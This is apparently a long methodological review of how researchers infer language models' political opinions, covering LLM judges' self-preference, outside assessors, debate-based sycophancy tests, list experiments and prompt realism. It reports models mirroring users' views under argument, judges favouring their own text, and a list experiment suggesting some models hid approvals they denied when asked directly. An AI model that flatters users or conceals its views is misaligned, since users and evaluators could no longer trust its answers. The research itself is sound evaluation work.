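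Żatuchin looked for self-preference by comparing every judge with every writer. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, five models each described products, scientific papers and films, and the same five then chose between each model's description and one written by a person. Żatuchin modelled the share of choices that went to the model-written text as

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ·[*i* = *j*] + error,

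where μ is the overall level, *a*ᵢ is how attractive writer *i*'s text is to every judge and *b*ⱼ is how much judge *j* likes model-written text in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own writing and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra share a model gives itself.

The estimate of γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of matching judges to writers as their "own" model, and 17 of them gave an estimate at least as large, so the result could easily be chance. The judges shared a far stronger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, which all five chose 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The experiment would very probably have detected an own-model premium of five points but can't exclude one of three. It covers five models from 2023 and 2024. The paper discloses that Żatuchin runs a company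 that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recompute the figures from Laurito and colleagues' public data.

Other recent work disagrees. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in all eight of its judges of medical answers, which ranked their own answers between 0.32 and 2.94 places too high. Models that wrote better answers did not show more of it. Claude Opus gave the best answers overall but had only the fourth-largest bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw gap between a judge's scores for its own and others' work ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model, and the apparent self-preference disappeared after controls. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared only answers that two outside models had scored within 0.25 of each other.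 According to Żatuchin's summary, eight of its 20 judges favoured their own work and nine favoured the work of others.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the texts contain. Żatuchin got a much larger premium, 0.148, by applying the same calculation to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. A model's own passage repeats its existing beliefs, so the model may choose it because it agrees with the content rather than because of the style. The same could be true of medical answers. This effect would help someone studying opinions, since they are trying to detect agreement. It helps little with article choice, however, because the model wrote both articles on instruction and at most one of them can match what it would have said unprompted.

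A model that scores familiar prose higher will favour its own text even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own. Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to self-recognition in 2024, but Żatuchin cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. *Self- and Other-Labels* found that telling the judge who wrote a text is enough to shift the scores, so it was sensible of Buyl and colleagues to attribute each description to "someone".

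### Having every model judge every model's articles

To separate a model's writing from its judging, a researcher can have every model judge every other model's articles as well as its own. Each pair still consists of a Democratic and a Republican article by the same writer. With invented figures for two models, the shares of Democratic choices might be:

| | Pairs written by A | Pairs written by B | Average for the judge |
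|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 76% | 60% | 68% |
| Judge B | 72% | 54% | 63% |
| Average for the writer | 74% | 57% | 65.5% |

Ordinary article choice would produce only two of these figures, 76% for A and 54% for B, so A would appear to lean 22 points further towards the Democrats than B. The full table shows that most of this gap comes from the articles. On average, the two judges chose the Democratic article 74% of the time when A had written the pair and 57% when B had, a difference of 17 points. When both models judged the same pairs, A chose the Democratic article 68% of the time and B 63%, a difference of only 5 points.

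The table also shows that, in this example, the models don't lean further when they read their own articles. The two self-judgements average 65%, and the other two figures average 66%.

The 17 points are worth reporting because they could mean that A argues better for Democrats than for Republicans, which an editor who uses A to draft articles would want to know. That would be a fact about A's writing, so it would be a mistake to report it as the side A prefers when it reads.

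Even the 5 points can partly reflect tastes that aren't political. Both judges read the same articles, so differences in quality or length contribute to the gap only if the judges weigh them differently. If the Democratic articles tend to be longer and A likes long articles more than B does, A will choose more Democratic articles. Matching the articles for length and format would reduce this problem.

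The overall average of 65.5% is even harder to interpret, because both models may favour the Democrats or both may have written better articles for them. Adding more models as judges won't necessarily settle which, since Laurito and colleagues' experiment shows that models can agree on a preference that people don't share. Having Democratic and Republican readers judge the writing in a sample of the pairs would be more informative. If readers from both parties found the Democratic articles better written, quality would explain at least some of the models' preference.

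The design is practical because each judgement is a single digit. Kennedy and colleagues' seven models and 1,000 political topics would require 98,000 choices, with every pair shown in both orders. Żatuchin's calculations suggest that adding models helps more than adding topics when looking for an own-model premium. Five models with 3,000 trials for each combination of writer and judge, or 75,000 in total, would have an 85% chance of detecting a premium of five points. Eight models with 200 trials per combination, or 12,800 in total, would have about the same chance.

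The models used as judges should come from several companies. Żatuchin reports in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) that judges favoured text from their own family of models by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no model scored its own output. Two versions of Llama would therefore be a poor substitute for two independent judges.

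## Other ways to infer opinions without asking for them

In self-evaluation, the tested model both writes the text and judges it, so either step can affect the result. Other methods use an outside assessor or involve no judging. In *PRISM* (2024), Azzopardi and Moshfeghi had models write essays on political propositions and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide which side each essay took. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues had a simulated user argue with each model and used another model to judge which position the tested model ended up taking. In *Hidden Topics* (2026), Chupilkin used the list experiment from survey research, asking models only how many statements on a list they agreed with and inferring their answer to a sensitive statement by subtraction.

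| Method | What the tested model does | Who judges | What else could produce the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Writes an essay on a proposition | GPT-3.5 Turbo | The assessor's own slant |
| Debate | Replies to a user who argues about a claim | Qwen3.5-397B | Yielding to argument |
| List experiment | Counts the statements it agrees with | Nobody | Miscounting |

### Essays with an outside assessor

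PRISM starts from a questionnaire, here the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. The researcher asks the model to write an essay on each proposition, such as "the rich are too highly taxed", instead of asking whether it agrees. The assessor reads the essay and labels it as strong agreement, agreement, neutrality, disagreement, strong disagreement or a refusal. The researcher then scores these labels as if they were the model's own answers to the questionnaire.

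Azzopardi and Moshfeghi tested 21 models from seven companies, and most came out economically left-wing and socially liberal. They also asked the models about the propositions directly. The positions from the two methods correlated at 0.83 on the economic axis and 0.56 on the social one. The order of the models on economics was therefore roughly the same under both methods, but their order on social questions depended much more on the method.

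The researchers attribute the mismatch to refusals and neutral answers, which were not equally common under the two methods. Their figures for individual models make this plausible:

| Model | Direct: neutral | Direct: refused | Essay: neutral | Essay: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 9% | 83% | 52% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 29% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| Average of all 21 models | 9% | 13% | 10% | 1% |

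When asked directly, Claude 2.1 took a side on only 8% of the 62 propositions, so its position on the compass was based on about five answers. It took a side on 47% when writing essays. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always chose a side when asked directly, but the assessor rated 29% of its essays neutral.

In Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's study, direct questions led to a neutral result or a refusal on about 22% of propositions, and essays on about 11%. The difference came from refusals, which were less common with essays. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi conclude that essays produced fewer neutral results too, and put the average neutral rate for essays at 6%, but the 21 rates they list average 10%, slightly more than for direct questions.

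A correlation between overall positions can't distinguish changed answers from missing ones. It would be more informative to count how often a model chose the same side under both methods, including only the propositions on which it chose a side both times. Röttger and colleagues similarly compared multiple-choice and free answers proposition by proposition.

PRISM can also map how far a model will go when told to take an extreme position. The researchers repeated the exercise with eight roles, such as a left-wing authoritarian, and plotted the resulting essays on the compass. In their follow-up, *POW* (2025), the area a model's essays covered ranged from 0.3% of the compass for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Few models produced authoritarian essays, or essays that were right-wing on economics and liberal on social questions.

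This area measures how readily a model follows an instruction, so it reveals little about which side the model favours by default. The default positions in the follow-up may also be unreliable, because it lists identical coordinates for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looks like a copying error.

### The assessor's own slant

A PRISM score depends on how accurately the assessor reads the essays. To check this, two people judged 124 essays, two for each proposition, and settled their differences by discussion. The assessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreed with them 88.6% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.774). The follow-up used the same assessor and reported 90.3% agreement on 248 essays (kappa 0.807).

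Those figures seem to cover only whether an essay agreed or disagreed with the proposition. The first kappa implies that the agreement expected by chance was

(0.886 − 0.774)/(1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.50,

which is what two equally common labels would produce. The follow-up also describes its own figure as "binary" agreement. The check therefore doesn't establish that the assessor can recognise a neutral essay or distinguish agreement from strong agreement, and both affect a model's position.

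An error rate of 11.4% would put about seven of the 62 propositions on the wrong side. If the errors fall evenly in both directions, they make every model look more centrist. If the assessor tends to read ambiguous essays as left-wing, the models appear to share a left-wing lean that comes from the assessor. Comparisons between models are safer because the same assessor reads every essay. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception because it was both the assessor and one of the 21 tested models, so PRISM had it evaluate its own essays.

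Models that label political text show such slants. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four models label 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. They showed each statement without a party's name and then with each of four parties' names. Attributing a statement to the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call it positive, while attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party made them 15.9 points less likely.

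Human coders in an earlier experiment reacted to those two names in the same way, but the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties swayed only the models. Some of this influence may be sensible, since a vague promise of "modern" immigration policy could mean different things from different parties. It is still a problem for an assessor that is supposed to score an essay only on its text. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the human coders least of the four models, scoring 0.43 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

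An assessor can also label slanted text as neutral. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), Kotte had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. With a plain prompt, the models labelled only 27.9 to 43.9% of the tweets as opposed, and they overused the label for tweets that took no side. Three other styles of prompt did not fix this. If PRISM's assessor made the same error, it would report some slanted models as neutral. Tweets are much shorter than essays, though, and Kotte's models differ from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

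More recent assessors still differ from people on finer judgements. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between the average score three models gave each of 100 replies and the average score three people gave it, on a seven-point scale from left to right. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by drawing the replies from the condition in which the models agreed least with one another.

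One safeguard is to use several assessors from companies whose models are not under test. *Templated or fully synthetic?* used three. They agreed least about the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the one from DeepSeek differed most from the other two. Comparing assessors shows on which topics the choice of assessor matters, but not which assessor is right.

### A user who argues

Nogueira and colleagues studied whether a model keeps its position when a user challenges it. They wrote 38 claims for a Brazilian setting, including that Brazil should create a wealth tax, and tested 13 models in Portuguese. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, with general instructions but no script, so it could respond to whatever the tested model wrote.

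Each claim has three simulated users, one who is undecided, one who supports the claim and one who opposes it. Each user has two separate five-turn conversations with the model. In the direct version, the user asks what the model thinks of the wealth tax, then presses it to pick a side and finally insists on an answer. In the debate version, the user must never ask for the model's opinion. The supporter argues for the tax with figures and foreign examples, the opponent argues against it, and the undecided user explores both sides before pressing the model on which side has the better evidence.

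The assessor, Qwen3.5-397B, reads the whole conversation. It classifies the model's last reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, neutral or a refusal, and must quote the words that support its verdict. Each model has 228 conversations, one for each combination of 38 claims, three users and two versions.

The three verdicts on a claim then become one class. For the wealth tax, the rules work like this:

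| Undecided user | User in favour | User against | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Agrees | Agrees | Neutral | Leans towards agreeing |
| Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | Sycophant |
| Disagrees | Agrees | Disagrees | Sycophant |
| Neutral | Disagrees | Agrees | Contrarian |
| Neutral | Agrees | Neutral | Inconsistent |

Disagreement has two matching classes, and a model that is neutral with all three users, or refuses all three, gets its own class. Nogueira and colleagues count a model as holding a position if it agrees, disagrees or leans either way. This standard is demanding because the model has to keep its view while a user argues against it for five turns. Meeting it is better evidence of a settled stance than a single answer to a questionnaire.

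### What happened in the debates

Most models did not meet it. The median share of topics on which a model mirrored the user was 50% in the direct version and 79% in the debate version. The abstract describes this as a two- to threefold increase, but the median rose by a factor of about 1.6, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick more than doubled. Still, mirroring increased in 12 of the 13 models. The table covers seven of them.

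| Model | Mirrors user: direct | Mirrors user: debate | Holds position: direct | Holds position: debate | Topics that change class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% | 50.0% | 60.5% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31.6% | 23.7% | 55.3% | 60.5% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% | 31.6% | 10.5% | 74% |
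| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% | 21.1% | 2.6% | 63% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9% | 89.5% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 24% |

Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 resisted mirroring the user best. Kimi was the only model that mirrored the user less often in debate. Haiku rarely mirrored users, but on about a fifth of the topics it disagreed with both supporters and opponents. This doesn't show that Haiku has an opinion, even if it isn't sycophancy, because the side it took still depended on the user's.

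The two versions often put the same model in different classes on the same topic, from 24% of topics for Mistral Large 3 to 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku 4.5. Mistral Large 3 mostly mirrored the user in both versions, so a low figure isn't a sign of firm opinions.

Opus 4.6 held positions on the same number of topics in the direct and debate versions, 21 of 38 (55.3%), but 17 topics changed class. For instance, it had a position on whether AI systems can be conscious only in the direct version, and on racial quotas only in the debate version. The 17 changes appear to include small ones, such as from agreeing to leaning towards agreement.

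Some of these changes are probably due to chance. When Nogueira and colleagues reran 148 conversations with the same settings, the verdict was the same in 79.1% of them. Classing a model as a sycophant on a topic takes two verdicts. If each had an independent 79.1% chance of repeating, both would repeat only about 63% of the time (0.791²), so more than a third of such topics could lose that class in a rerun. Verdicts are surely more stable than that on topics where a model always gives way. Even so, the lower divergence rates may be little more than noise, though the 74% rate is hard to explain by chance.

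The researchers don't report how often the class itself changes when the same version runs twice, so the divergence rates lack a baseline. They estimate that all 2,964 conversations cost $341, so measuring this would be affordable.

The assessor's verdicts are also somewhat uncertain. When four models assessed the same sample of 300 conversations, all four reached the same verdict on 70.3% of them, and at least three agreed on 91.3%. Grok 4.2 was the outlier, calling more replies neutral than the others did. The comparison did not include human readers, so it could not have detected a bias shared by all four models. Qwen3.5 and Opus 4.6 were also among the tested models, so Qwen3.5 judged its own conversations and Opus 4.6 argued with another copy of itself.

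### Yielding to argument

A model that supports the wealth tax when talking to supporters and opposes it when talking to opponents might be flattering each user. It might also be responding to the arguments it has just read, since each user presents only one side. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) had already found that models agreed more with a claim after reading arguments for it and less after reading arguments against it.

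Recent work on factual questions suggests that the two explanations are hard to distinguish. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a credible-looking source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was presented as the user's own belief. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that it was seeking the user's approval.

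Models that yielded less to users also made less use of good information. In a set where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from a trustworthy source. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's and 98% of the source's. By analogy, a model that keeps its position in a debate over a wealth tax may have a settled view of the tax, or it may be slow to change any answer. The analogy is loose because the wealth tax question has no agreed correct answer, so nobody can say how far a good argument should move the model.

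One way to separate flattery from persuasion is to vary what the user offers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure, where the user disagrees without giving new information, from evidence, where the user supplies some. A debate in which the user only repeats that the tax is a bad idea would test the effect of pressure. The simulated users here mixed pressure and evidence in both versions. Even in the direct version, users who took a side argued for it while asking for the model's view, so the two versions separate asking from arguing less cleanly than their names suggest.

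How long the pressure lasts also matters. In a sample of 300 conversations, the model's first reply sided with a partisan user 22% of the time in the direct version and 41% in debate. By the fifth reply, these rates had risen to 71% and 78%. The two versions therefore differ more in how quickly the model sides with the user than in how often it does so by the end. Because half of these users support each claim and half oppose it, a model with a fixed opinion would agree with about half of them by chance.

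A model that gives way to users can still lean one way. In the debate version, the models took a side when the user was undecided on 438 of the 494 combinations of model and topic, or 89%. The sycophant label doesn't depend on which side they took. A model that backs the wealth tax with an undecided user gets the same label as one that rejects it, if both later give way to partisans.

The verdict with the undecided user is the best indication in the study of which way a model leans when nobody is arguing for one side, so it should be reported alongside the class. But it isn't a pure default either. In debate, the models took a side in only 8% of their first replies to such users, and by the fifth reply the user was pressing them to say which side had the better evidence.

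A further experiment distinguished models that had no position from models that had one but gave it up. When a model had stayed neutral with the undecided user, it adopted the partisan's view in 84% of conversations if Opus 4.6 played the partisan, and in 77% if Sabiazinho-4, a small Brazilian model, did. When the model had already taken a side, it switched in 71% of conversations with Opus and 59% with Sabiazinho. The larger gap suggests that the quality of the argument matters more when the model already has a position. This fits persuasion a little better than flattery, because a model that was only flattering the user would give way to weak and strong arguments equally readily.

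### Counting agreements

Pollsters can use a list experiment when they suspect that people won't admit to an opinion, such as a prejudice. They give half of their respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list with a statement of that opinion added. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal which ones.

Chupilkin used four harmless statements: that two plus two equals five, that the Earth revolves around the Sun, that dolphins are mammals and that the Earth is flat. The sensitive statements were that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination and a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". He gave each model each list 100 times, in random order, with and without the extra statement. Here is what the counts might look like for mass surveillance, with invented numbers:

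| Number of statements the model agrees with | Runs without the statement | Runs with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 96 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 |
| Average | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The estimate is the difference between the averages:

τ = 2.40 − 2.00 = 0.40.

The model appears to agree with the statement about surveillance in 40% of runs. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24/100 + 0.04/100) ≈ 0.10, where 0.24 and 0.04 are the variances of the two sets of counts. The true share therefore probably lies between 30% and 50%.

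The subtraction works only if respondents who agree with the sensitive statement include it in their count, and if its presence doesn't change respondents' answers to the other statements. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) calls these assumptions "No Liars" and "No Design Effects".

### Approvals that direct questions missed

Chupilkin also put the sensitive statements to the models as yes-or-no questions, 100 times each.

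| Model | Approves in the list experiment | Approves when asked yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | All four | Mass surveillance |
| GPT-5 | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance |

The list experiment therefore revealed approvals in Sonnet and Gemini that they did not express when asked directly, but nothing new in GPT-5. Only Sonnet's approval of mass surveillance was hidden, since Gemini and GPT-5 also approved of it when asked directly. The abstract, however, mentions hidden approval in all three models.

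Chupilkin then asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, in case the models were avoiding a plain yes. Again, only Gemini's and GPT-5's scores for surveillance passed 50. The paper shows effect sizes only in charts, without exact figures, so it is hard to tell whether a typical hidden approval appeared in one run out of ten or in most runs.

The average count could rise because of a counting error rather than hidden approval of the added statement. If a model tends to report a higher number for a longer list, the average would rise whatever statement was added. Chupilkin tested for this by adding "The Sun rises in the West", and the average did not change in any of the models, which rules out a simple effect of length. The test is weaker evidence against confusion over unfamiliar material, because the added sentence is as plainly false as the claim that the Earth is flat. A model might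 easily exclude it and still be unsure how to count a moral claim among facts about planets and dolphins. A harmless but debatable statement would have been a stronger control.

The choice of harmless statements causes a different problem. Exactly two of them are true, so any competent model should answer 2 without the sensitive statement, and an answer of 3 with it reveals that the model agrees with that statement. The list was supposed to keep this private. *Nothing but the truth* describes how people may stop answering honestly when they agree or disagree with every harmless item, since their count would then expose them. Here the count exposes the model's opinion in every run. Using harmless statements on which the model's own answers vary would fix this, because a count of 3 could then come about in several ways.

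The gap between the two methods remains despite this flaw, but concealment becomes a less convincing explanation, because a model that was strategically hiding its approval of torture could easily have seen that answering 3 would reveal it. Perhaps post-training has taught Sonnet to answer no when asked directly whether torture can be justified, and this habit affects its answer less when it is asked for a count. Alternatively, the model may interpret the statement differently when it appears next to a series of true-or-false items. "Torture can sometimes be justified" is a weak claim that a single far-fetched example would satisfy, so in that setting the model may treat it as a logic question. Chupilkin cautions against interpreting the results as the model's true beliefs.

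The technique has a mixed record with people too. The review *Unraveling honest responding* found that it reduced the bias towards socially acceptable answers in 52% of the experiments that tried it. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) tested applications of the technique and found that most violated its basic assumptions. With language models, the approvals in Sonnet and Gemini have not yet been replicated, and a list experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found nothing.

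## How closely the tests resemble real use

Many people ask chatbots for essays or explanations, so readers may encounter a slant in those, but few would ask a chatbot how many statements on a list it agrees with. Resemblance to ordinary use is one half of ecological validity. A test can differ from ordinary use in its subject, wording or task, and the wording alone can change the result.

### What users ask about politics

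The best public evidence of what people type comes from chat logs such as WildChat, whose creators offered free access to two OpenAI models and recorded the conversations. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) searched such logs for prompts on six issues: immigration, climate change, AI adoption, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the Russia-Ukraine conflict, and the conflict of the United States and Israel with Iran. His counts add up to 1,313 prompts, of which 629 (48%) were requests for opinions, 468 (36%) for information and 216 (16%) for help with writing.

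These shares are rough. Chalkidis counts moral questions and predictions, such as "How will the war in Ukraine end?", as requests for an opinion, and he does not claim that the logs represent all users. Still, the logs are good evidence that some people ask chatbots what they think. Survey items are unrealistic in their format, which lists lettered options and requires a single letter as the answer.

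### Real, templated and model-written prompts

Logs cover issues unevenly. They contained only four prompts about the conflict with Iran, for example, because most of the conversations took place before it. Researchers therefore construct prompts, often by taking a real one, such as "give me a description of the timeline of war on terror", and replacing its subject with a blank that they fill with other subjects. Chalkidis made 2,700 prompts from templates like this. He had Claude Opus 4.8 write another 2,700 from detailed instructions, with 20 real prompts on each issue as examples. Both sets include all three kinds of request on every issue, from users who are neutral or take either side.

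Three people and three language models ranked the prompts in 120 sets by how likely a real person was to type them, with 1 the most realistic and ties allowed. Each set had one real prompt, one written by Claude and one made from a template. The people gave the real prompts an average rank of 1.25, Claude's 1.26 and the templated ones 1.53. The models gave the real prompts 1.71, Claude's 1.56 and the templated ones 2.26, so they ranked Claude's prompts as more realistic than the real ones.

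The three people agreed little, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, while the models scored 0.65. Templates therefore look artificial to models more reliably than to people. This could matter because a model that recognises a test may answer differently than it would answer a user, though Chalkidis did not check whether recognition changes the answers.

He did check whether the type of prompt changes the measured stance. GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 replied to both constructed sets, and three outside assessors, from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia, scored each reply from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral. The table shows GPT-5.4 mini's average lean when the user was supposed to be neutral.

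| Issue and direction of lean | Prompts | Information | Opinion | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, towards urgent action | Templated | 1.63 | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| Climate change, towards urgent action | Written by Claude | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine, towards Ukraine | Templated | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Russia and Ukraine, towards Ukraine | Written by Claude | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

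The likely cause is the phrase that fills the gap. For climate change it was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that some response is appropriate. For Ukraine it was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine". Chalkidis had discarded more suggestive versions, such as one beginning "the severity of".

Across the six issues, replies to neutral templates averaged 0.48 from the midpoint, compared with 0.07 for replies to Claude's prompts. Climate change and Ukraine account for 85% of this difference. On the other four issues, the two sets of replies differed by more than 0.1 only for writing requests about immigration and about Israel and the Palestinians. A template can therefore create much of a model's apparent lean on one issue and hardly affect it on another.

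The smaller lean is not necessarily the true one. Claude had instructions to make its neutral prompts even-handed, and an even-handed question tends to get an even-handed reply. A real user with no strong view may well write "the Russian invasion" and get a reply like those the templates produced. Also, no human checked the scores, so the three assessor models could share a misreading.

### Questionnaires and real queries

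Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared established questionnaires with real user queries as ways to measure values and personality traits, rather than political opinions. They gave eight open models two questionnaires about values such as benevolence and power, and two about traits such as agreeableness. They then took 104 queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column, each with five prepared replies, and computed the probability that each model would write each reply.

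To interpret a reply, they needed to know which values it expressed. The creators of this dataset had asked 681 people how close the replies were to their own thinking, and had given the same people short questionnaires. If identifying with a reply correlated strongly with, say, benevolence, the reply got that tag. A model's score for a value *c* is then

score(*c*) = (1/|*R*_c|) · Σ log Pr(*r* | query),

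where *R*_c is the set of replies with that tag and the sum runs over every reply *r* in it.

The two values questionnaires ranked a model's ten values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means identical orders). The ranking from the real queries correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28. For the five personality traits, the questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.77, but with the real queries at 0.26 and 0.11. No value or trait shifted in the same direction from questionnaires to real queries in all eight models, so a researcher can't correct a questionnaire profile with a fixed adjustment.

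Someone who cares about benevolence should agree with most items about it, and the models did so on the questionnaires. The value that an item targeted explained 53% of the variation in scores on the longer values questionnaire, compared with 23% when the value labels were shuffled. It explained about 4% with the real queries, no more than shuffled labels did.

Song and colleagues think the questionnaires produce this consistency because it is obvious what each item measures. A model that recognises the subject can give the same desirable answer each time. For example, "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness. When asked whether an item measured a given value or trait, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on the questionnaires and 0.09 on the real queries with their replies, where 1 is perfect.

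To test how much of the consistency comes from obvious wording, the researchers rewrote 84 items to be less obvious. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24% on the personality questionnaire. On the values questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, which could be chance (*p* = 0.078). The rewording also brought the questionnaire profiles closer to those from real queries. In four pairs of models, post-training had raised the consistency of answers to the original values items from 42% to 61%, but it made no difference to consistency on the rewritten items. Obvious wording therefore explains a good part of the consistency, more clearly for personality than for values.

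The scoring may be another reason for its absence from the real queries. The probability of a reply falls with every token. If each token has a probability of one half, a 50-token reply scores about −35 and a 60-token reply about −42, whatever the replies express. Song and colleagues' printed formula doesn't adjust for length. Their rule also accepts large correlations in both directions, so it admits replies that benevolent people strongly rejected, and the formula doesn't reverse the scores of those replies.

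When people rated the same replies, the target value explained 8.4% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 2.3% by chance. The replies therefore carry information about values, but log-probabilities may be a poor way to extract it. If the scores behind each value are mostly noise, their average will also be noisy and will agree poorly with any questionnaire. The same noise may then explain both the different profiles and the missing consistency. The test is also only partly realistic, since the queries came from users but the models didn't write the replies freely.

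### Requests and conversations from chat logs

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of political writing, based on real requests. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of conversations. GPT-4 picked out about 32,100 about politics, which the researchers grouped into 212 issues. About 8,700 of the prompts asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into 3,916 templates. They removed the issue and any hint of a stance but kept the original spelling, as in "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Ten models answered 636,000 of the possible combinations.

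Llama 3.1 70B graded the texts by sorting them into five classes, from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable, with a sixth for refusals. It and its smaller 8B version were among the ten models tested, so it graded its own texts and those of a closely related model. The researchers compared its labels with people's on 500 texts from a pilot and on 900 more, 90 from each model. It scored 0.77 on the pilot texts and 0.78 on the others, where 1 is perfect. On the pilot texts, it almost never confused a favourable text with an unfavourable one.

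With neutral wording, every model put at least half its texts in the same class on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of these its texts usually took a side. Some of this is unsurprising, because the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust. On 17 of 20 issues with figures for American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. However, the voters were volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues are not a representative sample.

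The neutral wording may have affected the results, as it may have in Chalkidis's experiment. Four of the five issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most neutral contain the word "ethics" or "impact", as in "the ethics of abortion", which suggests a debate. The five on which it was most favourable include "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", which are goals. The model may favour reducing emissions, but it might have written a more balanced essay on "the ethics of reducing carbon emissions". Testing reworded issues would show how much of the difference depends on the wording.

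Researchers can also study real conversations instead of writing prompts. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from a week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the replies called for interpretation rather than mainly facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values shown in those replies. It had also taken part in 91% of the sampled conversations, so it was mostly judging its own replies, but human reviewers found the listed values accurate 98.8% of the time.

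The researchers counted 3,307 different values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of them, usually when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

This test is as close to real use as a test can be, but its results reveal little about opinions on policy. A model can be helpful, professional and transparent while writing for or against a wealth tax. The instructions also counted a user's value as Claude's if Claude endorsed it and helped the user pursue it. If someone who cares about equality asks for a speech in favour of the tax, the list of Claude's values may include "equality" even though it came from the user.

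### The developers' own evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI built its prompts to mirror real use and framed each topic from five ideological perspectives, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. A language model graded the replies for five faults, including one-sided coverage, stating a personal political view and dismissing the user's view. The article describes the grader only as automated, so it is unclear whether it was also an OpenAI model.

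GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI reports that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. According to *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5*, OpenAI paired every prompt with a reference reply that followed its own Model Spec. The score therefore reflects OpenAI's idea of neutrality. None of the five faults separates left-wing from right-wing slant, so the score doesn't show which way a model leans.

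In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded pairs of replies for even-handedness, including pairs from its own model family. GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts as a check. The appendix reports that the two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. People who looked into this found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed although one reply sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked.

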